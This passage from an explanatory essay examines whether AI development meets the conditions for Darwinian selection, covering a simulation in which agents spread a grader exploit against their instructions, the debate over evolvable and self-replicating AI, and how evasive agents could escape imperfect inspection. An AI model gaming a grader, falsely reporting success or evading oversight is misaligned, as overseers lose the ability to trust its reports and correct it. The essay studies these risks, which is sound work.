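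In a Google DeepMind simulation, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. According to a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the agents had solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through their shared library, and they "solved" the other 34.

In these cases, the agents copy methods, and the reward is passing the check. People built the check and the shared record, but the agents decided what to copy, even though Vaid's instructions forbade it. If we count methods as the individuals, this meets Lewontin's conditions within a single problem, because the methods differ, agents take them from one another, and accepted methods spread further than rejected ones.

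Inheritance from one problem to the next was much weaker. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Repeated selection has little chance to improve a habit that has to start again with each task.

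The spread of cheating also depended on the model and on what honest agents did. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective after the check had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was labelled accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

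### Breeders, markets and ecosystems

Once a model is on the market, customers do some of the selecting by choosing which models to use. Competitors copy the features that sell, and the market rewards whatever buyers want or can be persuaded to accept. Hendrycks's argument is about this process. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since given a related warning in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026.

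They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich make almost the same distinction, between domesticated and feral AI.

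The ecosystem scenario has a precedent in Tierra, a simulation that Boudry describes, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of those parasites. None of the programs was intelligent, which supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's point that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human abilities. They also mention the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

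They think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and one of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Better agents are more likely to become parents, and their improved programming skills can help them write the next generation. The system meets Lewontin's conditions, but its designers still act as breeders because, as Boudry objects, they chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

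Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding is as safe as it sounds. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as milk yield. But AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Even if a developer breeds a model to be docile, the model may face different selection later. A social media platform might prefer versions that hold users' attention, and criminals versions that evade filters.

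Boudry replied in PNAS with *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks we are further from it than the trio suggest. He compares AI bred for attention or crime to addictive cigarettes and attributes the harm from both to human motives.

*Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that as AI becomes more complex, breeders will have to judge it by its behaviour alone, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but ten million uses will produce about ten disasters. Boudry answers that dog breeders also had to judge by behaviour. But a flawed model can harm far more people than one bad dog can, because a company may run it in millions of places at once.

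The reply also invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people have used this principle to block technologies whose benefits outweighed their risks, such as nuclear power. But he accepts that a different standard may apply to catastrophes, and supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. So the two sides disagree more about how soon the danger will arrive than about this remedy. Müller and colleagues think it may arrive soon, and cite studies in which existing AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without being explicitly told to.

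### Does deception need a reproductive stake?

To explain why current models only appear to deceive, Boudry contrasts them with a moth whose wing pattern misleads predators. The moth doesn't know about the deception, but the genes for the pattern become more common when it fools predators.

He draws support from Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, network designs and training methods, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Developers keep a parameter setting because it lowers the loss and a design because it learns well, not because either helps a system survive. A product may also consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there is no lasting individual to preserve.

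Drexler uses "selection" loosely here, since SGD doesn't choose among rival parameter settings. Developers do select whole systems when they release one model and retire another, and Drexler acknowledges that they deploy systems according to how well they serve people. The remaining argument is that AI systems survive by being useful, as farm animals do. Drexler still worries, mainly that AI will become extremely good at giving people what they seem to want, as social media did, and accepts that imitation of humans, reinforcement learning or economic pressure could produce self-preserving behaviour.

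The immediate harm from deception doesn't depend on whether it helps an AI reproduce. If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up a company's files, the files are just as vulnerable even if the lie doesn't help the agent spread. Müller and colleagues add that deception could come before evolution, because it gives an AI leverage over people that it might use to gain the ability to copy itself.

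A reproductive stake matters more for how deception changes over time, because it adds a selection pressure. If deceptive variants leave more copies, each generation can become better at deceiving than the last.

Current models may also have more at stake than Boudry allows, because their behaviour can be passed on to later models even if the models themselves are not copied. If users give high ratings to an answer that falsely claims success, and the developer trains the next model on highly rated answers, that kind of false claim becomes more common in the next model because it fooled people. The old model need not want this to happen, any more than the moth does.

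### When does a system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators need a way to tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They would check for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or parameters persist and pass to later versions.
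- Something changes these from one version to the next.
- Some versions do better than others, whether in tests, in the market or at avoiding detection.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The proposal would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of the agents' ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. These limits are clear, but most are prohibitions rather than measurements. The proposal doesn't specify how faithful inheritance or how strong selection must be before a system becomes risky.

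Even without exact thresholds, the list helps to separate the processes that already meet Lewontin's conditions from those that don't.

| Process | Who controls the copying? | Does it meet all three conditions today? |
|---|---|---|
| One run of SGD | Nothing is copied | No |
| Choosing among trained versions | Developers | Yes |
| Population-based training | Researchers, through a program | Yes |
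| Self-play | Researchers, through a program | Only if winners leave more copies |
| Training on other models' outputs | Whoever assembles the data | Yes, if a filter favours some traits |
| Market adoption | Companies and customers | Yes |
| Agents that share their work | Partly the agents | Yes for methods, but inheritance between tasks is weak |
| Identical running copies of one model | The company that runs them | No, because they have no heritable differences |

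The last row would change most if people lost control of the copying. A company may run a million copies of a model, but they all have the same parameters, and any notes they keep don't affect how many copies the company starts. If agents could rent computers and start copies of themselves, with their own notes and modified instructions, the copies would differ in ways that their offspring inherited. Those best at obtaining computers would become more common, so all three conditions would hold.

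If trained models could copy themselves, the processes that already meet Lewontin's conditions would still meet them, because the conditions don't depend on who is in control. A trained version now spreads if developers like its test results. One that could copy itself would spread by copying itself faster or by being harder to delete, whether or not anyone liked it. A single run of SGD would still not be selection, because it would still have no population.

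The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that three researchers want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction, because imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose each agent is replaced by ten copies of itself every generation, and inspectors delete 99% of the copies of ordinary agents but only 50% of the copies of an evasive type. Starting from 1,000 ordinary agents and one evasive one, three generations leave about one ordinary agent and 125 evasive ones.

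Imperfect inspection can still work, as with the deceivers that evaluators tried to catch. The inspectors need to keep every type below one surviving copy per parent, which in this example means catching more than 90% of each type. This is hard because it includes types that don't exist yet, and agents that can redesign themselves may produce new types faster than random mutation would.
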